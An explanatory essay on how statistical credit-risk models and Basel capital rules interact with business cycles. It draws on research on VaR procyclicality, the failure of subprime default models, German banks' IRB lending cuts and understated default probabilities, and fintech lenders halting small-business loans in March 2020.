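Daníelsson and colleagues sent a broader objection to the Basel Committee in 2001, while Basel II was still a proposal. They mainly criticized value-at-risk (VaR), which estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, fixed probability. They argued that such models treat risk like the weather, which forecasts cannot affect. In markets, risk is partly endogenous, meaning that it comes from the actions of market participants.

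In calm times this matters little, because some participants buy while others sell. In a crisis, those with similar models try to reduce the same risks in the same way. One bank sells, the price falls, the other banks' risk estimates rise, and they sell too. No bank has a reason to count the harm its sale does to the others. The statistical pattern also changes when participants act alike, so data from just before the crisis become useless for estimating risk during it. Here the joint selling causes correlated errors across the banks' models, because each model was fitted to a market in which the other banks weren't all selling.

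They gave two historical examples. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days, after banks, hedge funds and companies that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close their positions. In the crash of 1987, many institutions relied on portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fall, and the futures market stopped working properly when they all tried to sell. Both episodes show how dangerous a shared strategy can be, but they don't show that capital rules caused the similarity. The trades became popular because they were profitable or seemed safe.

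Daníelsson and colleagues simulated the effect of regulation on a market whose participants differ in their appetite for risk. Without VaR limits, the bolder firms buy when cautious banks have to sell. With the limits, the bolder firms are constrained too, so fewer buyers remain and prices fall further. In some cases the market collapses when it would not have without the limits. Diversity of models would not help much here, because the firms still want to do different things but the limits prevent them.

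The argument applies most directly to assets that banks trade every day. Ordinary business loans rarely change hands, and a bank that stops lending does not immediately lower the price of another bank's loans. It can still affect other banks more slowly, because a company that can't renew its loan may default on its suppliers, whose PDs then rise at those banks. Daníelsson and colleagues also extended their warning to loans, arguing that banks would lend too much at the top of the cycle and too little in a downturn, when the economy most needs credit.

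They also questioned a standard remedy, publishing more information about risk. Disclosure can prevent a crisis caused by ignorance. But if every bank relies more on the same public figures and less on its private information, the banks become more alike, and a crisis that does occur may be worse.

### How large the swing would be

By 2004 most economists in the debate accepted that capital requirements would rise in a recession if ratings responded to risk. *Procyclicality in Basel II* (Gordy and Howells, 2004) starts from that premise. Economists disagreed about how large the increase would be and whether banks would soften the effect themselves.

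Kashyap and Stein's estimates depend on how they treated companies that left the data. Of the 3,599 companies in their S&P sample, 542 disappeared by 2002 without a recorded default. Leaving them out would probably have made the downturn look milder, since companies that vanish tend to be weaker than those that stay, so they gave each missing company the average rating of similar companies that had survived. Across the whole sample, capital requirements then rose by 31% with defaulted companies removed, and by 86% with them included so that the measure also captured loan losses. They concluded that Basel II might, very roughly, almost double the pressure that recessions already put on banks' capital.

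Other estimates varied widely. Kashyap and Stein cite a study by Jordan, Peek and Rosengren of large US loans, in which capital requirements rose between 1996 and 2001 by about 20% with S&P ratings and by about 280% with the KMV model. If banks used different methods, they would not all need extra capital at the same time or in the same amount, which could soften their joint reaction even if they all saw the same recession coming.

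All of these estimates hold the loan portfolio fixed, although real banks change theirs. Valencia (2006), in *Basel II and Business Cycles*, reports that Gordy and Howells found smaller swings when they simulated a bank that actively managed its portfolio. The economist Charles Goodhart, one of the critics from 2001, asked in *Discussant to M. Gordy and B. Howells* where banks replacing weak borrowers with strong ones would find all these better borrowers in a recession. It's much harder for all banks to improve their portfolios this way at once than for one bank to do it. Kashyap and Stein add that steady requirements at a bank that actively manages its portfolio may only mean that it has cut off its riskier customers, which is what worries regulators.

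Valencia gives the most direct defence of risk-based capital requirements. In his model, a bank that looks far ahead knows that its requirement will rise in a downturn, so it holds a buffer above the minimum. After a bad shock, lending still falls more than it would under fixed requirements, but the difference is small, even when the shock is large and requirements are very volatile. The bank in the model cannot sell shares, so the result does not depend on easy access to new capital.

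This result assumes that the bank in the model knows the correct distribution of shocks to the economy and that each shock is independent of the last. A regime shift breaks both assumptions, because past data gave little sign of it and because it lasts. Kashyap and Stein expected buffers to fall short for a similar reason. A sensible bank holds a large enough buffer to get through the conditions it expects, but a recession is almost by definition worse than expected. A bank that has gone ten years without a crisis may well conclude that a small buffer is enough.

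The economists Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez put both sides into one dynamic model in *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2013). Banks in the model cannot raise equity in every period, so they hold capital buffers as a precaution. Basel II makes their lending considerably more procyclical than flat capital requirements do, but it also makes the banks safer. It is therefore the better rule unless bank failures cost society little. When failures are very costly, the best requirements are higher than under Basel II but vary less over the cycle.

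This is probably the strongest argument for risk-sensitive capital. A bank that holds too little capital in a recession may fail and stop lending altogether. But a theoretical model can't show how large either effect is. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2009) noted that, for lack of data, researchers had assessed the cyclicality of Basel II with simulations. Five years earlier, in *Comments on M. Gordy and B. Howells “Procyclicality in Basel II”* (2004), the economist Claudio Borio had agreed that the degree of procyclicality was hard to gauge but worth watching. Direct evidence came after the 2008 crisis, when Behn and colleagues found that German banks cut loans under the IRB approach by more than they cut loans to the same companies under fixed requirements.

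### Downturn estimates, buffers and floors

Basel II already contained one safeguard. Banks that estimate their own LGD must use the loss they would expect in a downturn, when collateral such as property sells for less. K is proportional to LGD. Without this rule, if the LGD in the worked example rose from 35% to 45% as the PD doubled, the requirement would go from 5.7% to 9.2%, an increase of 60% instead of the 24% when LGD is fixed. With a downturn estimate, the bank holds the extra capital for the higher LGD in advance. It must still judge how bad a downturn could be, though it may never have observed one that bad.

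Kashyap and Stein wanted regulators to change the formula with the state of the economy. In good times, regulators would keep the one-in-a-thousand standard for bank failure. In a recession, when capital is scarce, they would accept a higher risk, for example one in 200. Riskier loans would still need more capital than safer ones at any given time. In the worked example, relaxing the standard to about one in 390 would be enough to keep the requirement at 7.4% when the PD doubles. *Fed's Gordy criticises Basel II procyclicality adjustment* reported that Michael Gordy favoured a related method, in which a regulator could let banks hold less than the usual 8% in a downturn while they went on publishing their unadjusted risk figures. Banks could then keep informative ratings without those ratings determining how much they lend.

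Basel III, the revision that followed the 2008 crisis, adopted the idea by adding two buffers on top of the minimum. The conservation buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, the sum of a bank's assets, each multiplied by its risk weight. A bank may draw on this buffer in bad times but must then restrict dividends and bonuses. National authorities set the countercyclical buffer, normally between 0% and 2.5%, raising it when credit grows too fast and releasing it when trouble comes.

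In the worked example, a conservation buffer would raise the bank's capital from $7.39 million to $9.69 million, a ratio of 10.5%. After the recession, the bank could keep $100 million of loans and still have a ratio of just over 8%. The buffer is therefore large enough for that shock if the bank is willing to use it, but managers who want to protect dividends may prefer to lend less.

A countercyclical buffer avoids this problem because releasing it lowers the requirement itself. But an authority can release only what it has already built up, and Daníelsson and colleagues pointed out that the business cycle is notoriously hard to predict. Behn and colleagues question whether such a buffer would have helped against a shock as severe and unexpected as the one in 2008. Regulators who rely on data from years of growth can make the same mistake as the banks.

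The output floor instead limits how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement. This protects against models that understate risk, whether by accident or because low estimates save the bank money. The Basel II text published by BIS set temporary floors of 95%, 90% and then 80% of the 1988 requirement. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a permanent floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standardised approach.

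Where the floor binds, it also weakens the link between PDs and capital. Suppose a bank lends only to companies with a standardised risk weight of 100%. If their PD rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, the model-based weight rises from 30% to 63%, but the requirement stays at the floor of 72.5%, so the bank has no capital-related reason to cut lending. However, within that range a riskier loan needs no more capital than a safe one, which was also the problem with the 1988 rules.

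Adoption has been uneven. The EU has applied the floor since January 2025, starting at 50% and rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans to companies without a credit rating. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, but kept 2030 as the date for the full floor. In the US, a 2010 law already prevents the largest banks from using their models to go below the standardised requirement. US regulators proposed in July 2023 to remove banks' own models from credit risk requirements, but did not adopt that version after banks strongly opposed it.

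The countries have also used the countercyclical buffer differently. The Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero in March 2020 and raised it to 2% in July 2023. The US Federal Reserve kept its rate at zero from the buffer's introduction through 2025, so it would have had no buffer to release in a crisis.

### Comparable models and similar models

If two banks give the same borrower very different probabilities of default, investors can't tell whether a bank with low capital requirements is safe or merely optimistic. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The banks ranked them in much the same order of risk but disagreed about the level of risk. For most banks, the disagreement would move a 10% capital ratio by less than one percentage point, but in the extreme cases it would move the ratio by about two points in either direction.

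The agreement on how to rank borrowers matters for shared errors because it suggests that banks' models already told good borrowers from bad ones in similar ways before regulators tried to bring the models closer together. Much of the visible difference between them was in how cautious each bank was.

Regulators have since narrowed the differences. The 2017 agreement set a minimum PD of 0.05% for corporate loans and stopped banks from estimating their own LGD for large companies. The ECB inspected models at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021, and EU guidelines set out in detail how to define a default and calculate a long-run average default rate. These steps make it harder for a bank to hold less capital by understating risk, which some banks appear to have done. They also lead banks to use the same definitions and methods, and sometimes the same numbers.

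A higher correlation between models' errors is not enough to show that standardisation has done damage. In the earlier case of ten models, the errors had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, which gave the average error a variance of 0.55. If regulators remove half of the separate part of each model's variance, the correlation rises to 0.67. But the variance of the average error falls slightly, to 0.525, because the separate part has shrunk and the shared part has not grown, so the banking system is no worse off.

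Rules would do damage if they added to the errors that banks share. If every bank must use the same loss given default (LGD) for large companies and that figure is too low, each will hold too little capital against the same loans. Shared errors would also grow if a cautious bank had a model that gave weight to an earlier recession, and supervisors persuaded it to drop the model because the estimates were far from those of its peers. A supervisor who compares banks only in years of growth cannot easily tell such a bank from one whose model is wrong.

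## Loan records from the subprime boom and the 2008 crisis

A default model can start to fail long before a crisis. US subprime mortgages issued from 2001 onwards defaulted more often than a model fitted to earlier loans predicted, and the gap grew every year, even while house prices were still rising. In Germany, the recession that followed Lehman Brothers' failure in September 2008 raised capital requirements for some business loans but not others, so researchers could measure how much the requirements themselves reduced lending.

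### Why subprime lenders stopped collecting soft information

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people who have recently had trouble with credit. A lender can keep such a loan and collect the payments, or securitize it, which means selling it to investors as part of a large pool. Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. The investors saw hard information, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value), but not whether a loan officer had doubts about the borrower's job or suspected that an appraiser had overvalued the house.

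Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that lenders responded by making loans that looked good on the variables they reported to investors, even when other information showed that the borrower was a worse risk.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, but 80 have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 50% chance. A lender can tell them apart only by spending $1,000 per applicant on interviews and checks. It loses an average of $20,000 on each loan to a risky applicant if it keeps the loan, and nothing if it sells the loan. Since one in five applicants is risky, a lender that keeps all its loans avoids an average loss of $4,000 per applicant by checking. If it expects to sell 30% of its loans, it avoids $2,800, which is still more than the checks cost. If it expects to sell 85%, it avoids only $600 and does better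 to approve everyone.

The default rate among borrowers with this score and ratio then rises from 5% to 14%. A model fitted to the older loans still predicts 5%, because those loans went only to borrowers who had passed the checks, and no feature in the data shows that the checks have stopped.

This can happen even when investors expect it. An earlier draft of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) has a formal model in which investors know that lenders may skip the checks and therefore pay less for the loans. Lenders still skip the checks once they sell a large enough share of their loans, because a careful lender cannot prove it made them and gets the same low price. The defaults surprise only people who still use the old statistical model.

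A relationship in past data can break down when people's incentives change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. In the subprime market, the models helped change lenders' incentives. Rating agencies and investors valued loans with models that used only hard information, so lenders earned nothing for collecting any other kind. The loans they then made no longer resembled the loans used to build the models.

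### Interest rates as a trace of soft information

Soft information leaves no record, so Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of it in interest rates. If loan officers know things about borrowers that the data don't show, people with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio will pay different rates. Their draft covers about 2.9 million securitized subprime loans for first-time home purchases. Credit score and loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and 50% in 2006.

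Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score. The standard deviation of rates shrank by about 0.15 percentage points a year for scores below 600, and by about 0.05 points for higher scores. The loss of soft information should have the clearest effect at low scores, because that is where it is most useful for judging borrowers.

Rajan and colleagues considered several other explanations. Mortgage contracts became more standardized, but the pattern remained after they adjusted for this. Cheaper funding might have led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, but lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, widening the spread of rates. Borrowers might also have learned to inflate their credit scores. Inflated scores should fall soon after the loan is made, but such falls were more common among people with high scores, for whom the default model worked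 best.

The weak link between interest rates and credit scores in 1997 could mean that lenders knew their borrowers well, but it could also mean that they set rates haphazardly or charged more to people who bargained badly. In the published version, Rajan and colleagues found that interest rates became worse at predicting default as securitization increased, which suggests that the earlier variation contained information about risk.

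### Errors of a model fitted to the loans of 1997 to 2000

To see how the change affected predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized about 35% of subprime loans. Its features included credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and loan type, with separate weights for borrowers who had documented their income and assets and for those who had not. The researchers then used the model, unchanged, to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model's average prediction is the actual default rate minus its average error.

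| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 points |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 points |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 points |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 points |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 points |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 points |

According to the model, the 2006 loans were safer than the 2001 loans. The average credit score had risen from 611 to 636, but the actual default rate doubled. The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among the 2006 loans, a credit score 100 points lower was associated with an error about 11 percentage points larger.

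Lenders also need soft information more when a borrower provides few documents. Rajan and colleagues therefore compared loans with full documentation to loans with little or none, this time refitting the models each year on all earlier loans. The two groups had similar errors in 2001 and 2002. By 2006, the average error was 20.1 points for loans with little or no documentation and 9.8 points for the rest. Both groups of borrowers lived largely in the same areas, so local unemployment or falling house prices would have affected both. Borrowers with little or no documentation could still have been more vulnerable to these changes.

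The model seems to have predicted defaults well at first, while securitization was still low. When Rajan and colleagues used loans from 1997 onwards to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average errors were about one point, small enough to be due to chance.

### How much of the error house prices explain

Falling house prices clearly contributed to the errors for loans made in 2005 and 2006, because a borrower whose home is worth less than the loan cannot repay it by selling. They do not explain the errors for loans made from 2001 to 2004, since national prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made.

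Refitting the model on all loans up to the previous year reduced the average error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points. Rajan and colleagues then added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which reduced the error to 6.1 points. For 2005 loans, the error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points and then to 4.9. Adjusting for house prices left about half of the refitted model's error. The remaining error was only a third of the original model's error for 2005 loans and a quarter for 2006 loans.

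Both adjustments use information that no lender had in time. At the start of 2006, a lender could not know house prices in 2008 and had not yet seen two full years of payments on any loan from 2005, or on most loans from 2004. So a model that a lender kept up to date would probably have made larger errors than these.

The remaining error is not a clean measure of lost soft information either, because the model learned from years when house prices mostly rose and may underestimate defaults when they fall. The two causes can also combine. A borrower whom a careful lender would have rejected may avoid default while prices rise, because she can sell the house or borrow more against it, but default once prices stop rising. Rajan and colleagues accept that this combination could explain some of the error.

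Their data do not show how much each lender securitized, so most of their evidence comes from comparing different years, and many other things changed between those years too. They cite a study by Benjamin Keys and others, including Seru and Vig, that avoids this problem by comparing loans with similar risk characteristics. The loans that lenders were more likely to securitize defaulted more often.

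### Would other models have made the same mistake?

Rajan and colleagues fitted only one type of model, but their explanation implies that others would have erred in the same direction. If people with a given credit score and loan-to-value ratio become more likely to default, any model that learned from older loans and uses only those features will understate their risk. A more flexible model would learn the old relationship more precisely. Training on a longer history could increase the error by adding more loans from before the change.

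A lender that kept its loans and continued to check applicants could have used the same model safely, because its new borrowers would still have been similar to its old ones. By this account, differences in how lenders chose borrowers would have protected the market better than differences in their models.

The industry's own models seem to have made the same mistake. In November 2007, the rating agency S&P raised its model's predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%. For a mortgage pool's safest securities to get the top rating, AAA, the pool needed a cushion of lower-ranking securities whose holders would take the first losses. Rating agencies decided how large that cushion had to be. If they had seen the problem coming, pools with larger prediction errors should have had larger cushions. Rajan and colleagues found hardly any such relationship among pools of loans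 from 2005 and 2006, and concluded that the agencies either missed the change or overlooked it. This was also a monoculture, since many investors relied on the same few agencies.

### German loans to the same company

In subprime lending, the predictions were wrong. Behn and colleagues, by contrast, studied German banks that reacted together when their models correctly showed that borrowers had become riskier.

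Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Banks that chose the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach moved their loans to it in stages, one business unit at a time. Loans not yet moved kept a fixed capital requirement. Of the 1,825 banks in the study, 41 used the IRB approach, and by early 2008 they had moved an average of 62% of their loans. The average point-in-time probability of default (PD) from their models rose from about 4% to nearly 8% in the recession. The average capital requirement for IRB loans rose by 0.54 percentage points, from about 3.5% of the loan to 4.0%.

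Comparing lending by banks that used the IRB approach with lending by other banks would not be enough, because the IRB banks were much larger and the global crisis may have hurt them more. Their customers may also have wanted to borrow less.

Suppose a company that makes machine tools borrows from banks A and B. Bank A already uses the IRB approach for its loans to manufacturers, but bank B so far uses it only for its loans to shops. If bank A cuts its loan to the company by more than bank B does, weaker demand can't explain the difference, because both loans are to the same company. If bank A cuts more because it is in worse shape than bank B, it should also make deeper cuts to the loans it has not yet moved to the IRB approach. With many such pairs, researchers can separate the effect of the capital rule from the condition of each company and each bank.

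Behn and colleagues found 7,159 companies that each had an IRB loan from one bank and a loan with a fixed requirement from another, where both banks used the IRB approach. The banks cut the IRB loans by 3.5% to 3.9% more than the other loans, depending on the adjustments. For comparison, the average loan in their data shrank by almost 4% over the crisis. The estimated difference roughly halved when they added companies outside this comparison, including those that borrowed from only one bank. Banks may have been more lenient with companies that had no other lender, but differences in demand are hard to rule out without a second loan to compare.

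They also compared banks on only the loans with fixed requirements. After adjusting for banks' size, capital and other characteristics, they found that banks using the IRB approach for other loans had not cut these loans significantly more than other banks. A loss of funding is therefore an unlikely explanation, since a bank short of funding would have had reason to cut both kinds of loan.

The crisis could not have influenced which loans the banks moved first, because they had submitted their plans to the supervisor in 2006. They also could not select individual loans to move, or move loans back. They started with the business units where they lent the most and had the most data. If anything, banks cut loans less in those units during the crisis, so starting with them may make the estimate slightly too low.

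The design measures the gap between IRB loans and other loans, which can differ from the rule's effect on total lending. If banks had moved money from IRB loans to other loans, a gap of almost 4% could have appeared without any fall in total lending. If they had instead cut both kinds to protect their capital, the gap would understate the rule's effect.

### Thin capital and companies' total borrowing

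The rise in capital requirements could have caused a much larger cut. A bank that held only IRB loans and exactly the required capital would have had to shrink its lending by about 13% when the requirement rose from 3.5% to 4.0%. Real banks had other assets and some spare capital, so they probably needed to cut much less. Among banks using the IRB approach, those with capital ratios below the median cut their IRB loans by 2.9% more than the others.

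Banks also chose the cuts that would free the most capital. They reduced lending most to companies whose estimated risk had risen most, and they cut IRB loans of above-median size by 9.7% more than smaller ones. Having a loan under the IRB approach did not make banks significantly more likely to end the lending relationship.

On the whole, companies did not manage to make up for the lost lending by borrowing more from other banks. Total borrowing fell by about 5% to 10% more for a company with only IRB loans than for one with only fixed-requirement loans. This gap is larger than the one between individual loans because a company's largest loan has the most effect on its total. If a company has one loan of €20 million and another of €2 million, and its bank cuts only the large one by 10%, the average cut per loan is 5% but the company's borrowing falls by 9%.

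Several factors likely kept companies from switching lenders. Other banks on the IRB approach faced the same recession, so they too would have needed more capital for a new loan to a company whose risk had risen. The banks with fixed requirements were mostly small, while the average loan in the data was €16 million. A new lender would also have lacked the soft information that the existing lender had built up. Behn and colleagues found only weak evidence that companies dependent on IRB loans paid more for credit, which suggests that banks mainly limited how much they lent instead of raising the price.

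Behn and colleagues do not weigh the harm to companies against any gain in the banks' safety. Their records include only loans of at least €1.5 million, so they show little about the smallest businesses.

### Did the banks' models understate defaults?

The German banks were right that risk had risen, but their estimates of its level may still have been wrong. Behn and Haselmann examined those estimates with Vikrant Vig, who also worked on the subprime study, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2015). They used the same gradual introduction of the IRB approach. Banks also estimated PDs for loans they had not yet moved to that approach, but those estimates had no effect on capital requirements. Comparing the two groups of loans therefore shows how estimates differ when a low number saves the bank money. The data cover 45 banks between 2008 and 2012.

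| | Loans whose PD affected capital | Loans whose PD did not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.1% to 3.0%, depending on the year | 1.9% to 2.6%, depending on the year |
| Average risk weight | 49% | 62% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The loans with the lower estimated probabilities of default (PDs) defaulted more often. On average, the PDs that affected capital were about 0.8 percentage points too low, while the other PDs showed no significant error. The average PDs in both groups are lower than in the study of lending, probably because they exclude loans already in default.

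An unexpected recession cannot explain this pattern, because it would have made both sets of estimates too low, and the errors should have faded in the recovery. But the default probabilities that affected capital were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012.

The two groups might have contained different companies, so the economists also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. All banks should estimate similar PDs for a company, whatever the terms of their loans, because a default on one loan normally counts as a default on all of them. In a later version, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) report that PDs were still 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. They estimate that replacing the reported PDs with actual default rates would have increased the capital required for IRB loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

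The banks seem to have known more than their PDs showed. They charged higher interest rates on the loans whose risk they understated, even among loans to the same company. The economists had to infer these rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, which was possible for only about 12,000 observations. The German banks kept the loans in this study, and their interest rates remained a better guide to risk than the PDs they reported to the supervisor, whereas US subprime lenders sold most of their loans and their interest rates became less informative about default.

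### A shared incentive as a source of shared error

Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital. With the standard assumptions in the Basel formula, lowering a PD from 1% to 0.5% reduces the risk weight from 92% to 70%, but lowering the PD from 3% to 2.5% reduces the risk weight only from 128% to 122%. The gap between the two groups of loans was largest for companies with low PDs, and Behn and colleagues found no significant gap in the errors for companies with above-median PDs. The 2021 version adds that banks short of capital and banks whose balance sheets were mostly loans reported lower PDs than other banks for the same company. Banks with little capital had also cut their IRB loans most after Lehman failed. A shortage of capital therefore seems to have encouraged both understated risk and deeper cuts in lending.

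Two explanations that put less blame on the banks fit the evidence less well. First, banks might have made cautious estimates for the loans they had not yet moved, to win the supervisor's approval. Those estimates were slightly high from 2009 onwards, but that does not explain why the estimates for the loans already moved were too low. Second, the rules may have stopped banks from correcting models they knew to be wrong. A loan officer could override a PD, but too many overrides could lead the supervisor to demand a new model. If rigid rules were the cause, the advanced version of the IRB approach should have worked better, because it lets banks estimate more for themselves. But its loans generally had lower risk weights and always had higher losses.

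None of this requires fraud, and Behn and colleagues do not allege it. They found no significant drop in a company's PD when a bank moved an existing loan to the IRB approach. But PDs understated default risk more for loans made in the year after the reform than for IRB loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for a particular value.

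A bank can understate risk without changing any number by hand. Suppose the true PD of a group of companies is 1% and a bank builds three reasonable models, each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the bank always adopts the model with the lowest PD, it will report 0.83% on average, which is 17% too low. If ten banks do this with unrelated models, their average will still be about 0.83%. Loan officers could also understate the PD by leaving out unfavorable soft information that they still use to set the interest rate.

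Such an incentive is therefore another reason, along with shared data and shared vendors, that models go wrong together. Adding more models does not help, because each bank selects in the same direction. A test for correlation can also miss the problem. In the example, the ten banks' errors are entirely uncorrelated, even though every bank's PD is too low on average. A supervisor would find the problem by comparing PDs with actual defaults or with the interest rates that banks charge.

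In the final article, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) conclude that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. This does not imply that every bank underreported risk, or that all were wrong by the same amount.

### Two banks' errors on one borrower

None of these studies measures whether lenders' errors coincide. Rajan and colleagues fitted one model to the whole subprime market. The study of German lending compares how much banks cut lending and provides little evidence about the accuracy of their forecasts. The study of German default probabilities comes closest, because it contains different banks' estimates for the same company, but it uses them to test which kind of loan has the larger average error.

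Correlating the banks' errors company by company would not be enough. The errors of almost any two banks would look nearly identical, even if their models had nothing in common, because both banks face the same outcome. Suppose two banks give a company PDs of 1% and 3%. Their estimates are off by 99 and 97 percentage points if the company defaults, and by 1 and 3 points if it does not.

Researchers could instead split companies by whether bank A or bank B gave the higher probability of default (PD), then compare each bank's estimates with the share of companies in each group that later defaulted. One bank's PD should help to correct the other's if their errors are mostly separate. If both banks miss the same risks, companies that both rate as safe will default more often than either predicts. Germany's credit register has the data for this test, since it records several banks' PDs for the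 same company and any later default.

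## Automated lenders in the pandemic and after

By 2020, many US companies were lending online using only hard information, such as credit scores and bank statements. These fintech lenders take no deposits. They use statistical models to assess applicants and can approve a small business within minutes. The pandemic was their first large economic shock, and many stopped lending within weeks. The economists who studied this collapse most closely first attributed it to lost funding and later to the models.

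### A lending platform in March 2020

Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied a US platform that forwards small businesses' applications to dozens of fintech lenders. It handled roughly a tenth of such lending in 2019. Each application went to 5.5 lenders on average, and the platform recorded every lender's answer. The economists could therefore count the businesses that wanted loans separately from the offers they received. Their draft of November 2022, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, compares the two halves of the month:

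| | March 1–14, 2020 | March 15–31, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,667 | 4,803 |
| Owner's average credit score | 657 | 680 |
| Average bank balance | $21,045 | $29,716 |
| Share who received at least one offer | 44% | 18% |
| Average annual interest rate offered | 93% | 64% |

In March 2020, 7,470 businesses applied, compared with 3,157 a year earlier. Daily offers peaked at just over 500 in the middle of the month and fell below 100 in its last days. An applicant's chance of getting any offer fell from 48% at the start of the month to 14% at the end. By the last week, lenders were making 80% fewer loans than in February.

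The applicants looked safer than usual only because their data described earlier months. A café that applied on March 20, for example, submitted bank statements for the previous three months, when its tables were still full. If lenders had kept their old criteria, they would have approved a larger share of applicants in late March than before. Interest rates on offers from the same lender to similar applicants rose by about four percentage points in the last week, even though the overall average fell. The average probably fell because applicants had better scores and the most expensive lenders had left.

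Ben-David and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Lenders were not overwhelmed, since they still typically replied within a day. Only four of the platform's lenders switched to lending under the Paycheck Protection Program, the government's aid scheme for small businesses, which became law on March 27. The collapse also reached beyond the platform, with seven of the largest online personal lenders making 47% fewer loans in the last week of March than in an average week of January and February.

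### The evidence for lost funding

A bank can lend out of its deposits, which usually grow in a crisis, but a fintech lender often borrows against the loans it has already made or sells its loans to investors. Suppose a lender can draw on its credit line only while fewer than 10% of its customers are behind on payments. If a lockdown pushes that share to 15%, the lender can't fund any new loans, even to a pharmacy with record sales. Many small businesses repay fintech loans daily or weekly, so the lender can reach the limit within days.

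At OnDeck, then the only listed US company that specialized in fintech loans to small businesses, the share of loans with overdue payments rose from 7.6% at the end of 2019 to 22% at the end of March 2020. Investors also became wary of buying such loans. A lower-ranking note backed by loans from another lender, Kabbage, had traded slightly above its face value of 100 but sold for about 6 in early April.

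The study's first draft, *Why Did Small Business Fintech Lending Dry Up During March 2020?* (2021), concluded that a loss of funding best fitted the evidence. A typical lender kept accepting applicants at about its February rate until its acceptance rate suddenly dropped to zero or close to it, with no gradual tightening beforehand. The chance of an offer fell by about the same proportion for applicants who would have had a good chance in January as for those who would have had a poor one. This fits a shortage of money, which forces a lender to refuse everyone, better than a concern about risk, which would have led lenders to turn away the weakest applicants first.

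Lenders with the riskiest customers also tended to stop lending first, as one would expect if their existing loans went bad fastest. Three of them were still lending in April, though much less than before.

The strongest test in the 2022 draft compares different lenders' responses to the same application, much as the German study compared two banks' loans to the same company. Suppose a builder applies to lender A, which mostly serves people with poor credit, and to lender B, which is stricter. In January, lenders like A were more likely than lenders like B to make an offer. After March 12, they were no more likely to do so. A change in the builder's credit risk alone would not explain this, because it should have made both lenders more cautious and still left A more willing than B. The true change was probably larger, because the comparison excludes lenders that had already left the platform.

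### The evidence for distrust of the models

In the version published in the *Review of Finance* in 2025, Ben-David and colleagues changed their emphasis, writing that most lenders cut back or stopped "likely due to the heightened risk of model miscalibration". By this account, lenders kept using models fitted to better times until they realized the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending.

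Much of the evidence fits both explanations, because a lender will suddenly stop lending to everyone whether it distrusts its model or has run out of money. The 2022 draft had already acknowledged this.

The better evidence of a problem with the models is that lenders adjusted so little before they stopped lending. Interest rates and loan sizes hardly depended on how exposed an applicant was to the pandemic, whereas a lender that accounted for this exposure would have charged a hotel more than an accountant. Lenders did adjust for restaurants, whose chance of an offer fell by about 18 percentage points more than that of other businesses. A state lockdown reduced the chance of an offer by only about 5 points. Ben-David and colleagues also found no shift of credit towards applicants with higher scores. These findings suggest that the models left out exposure to the pandemic, the most important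 fact about an applicant in March 2020, but they do not show that this was why lenders stopped.

Lenders who served borrowers with poor credit had the most reason to doubt their models, because those borrowers are closest to default and a shock changes their prospects most. This weakens an objection in the 2022 draft to the explanation that lenders stopped because they distrusted their models. The objection was that the strictest lenders should then have been the most worried, yet they carried on for longer. Comparing lenders' answers to the same application holds the applicant's risk constant, but not each lender's confidence in its own model.

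Banks had deposits to lend, so their approval rates help show whether lenders cut back because they lost funding or because they distrusted their models. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that banks approved the same share of small business applications in early 2020 as before. But in an index from the loan marketplace Biz2Credit, approval rates fell between March 2019 and March 2020 from 57% to 30% at alternative lenders, from 27% to 15% at large banks and from 49% to 39% at small banks. The proportional fall was almost as large at large banks as at alternative lenders. Large banks tend to judge small businesses by hard information, while small banks rely more on soft information, so this pattern fits distrust of the models better than lost funding. However, the index is based on only 1,000 applications, and the lenders and applicants may have differed between the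 two years.

The companies gave both reasons. OnDeck told investors that it had tightened its criteria, stopped lending to certain industries and made its cash position its top priority. Kabbage said that it had cut credit lines to save cash. The head of Fundera, another loan marketplace, said that no model could predict at that point whether a borrower would repay.

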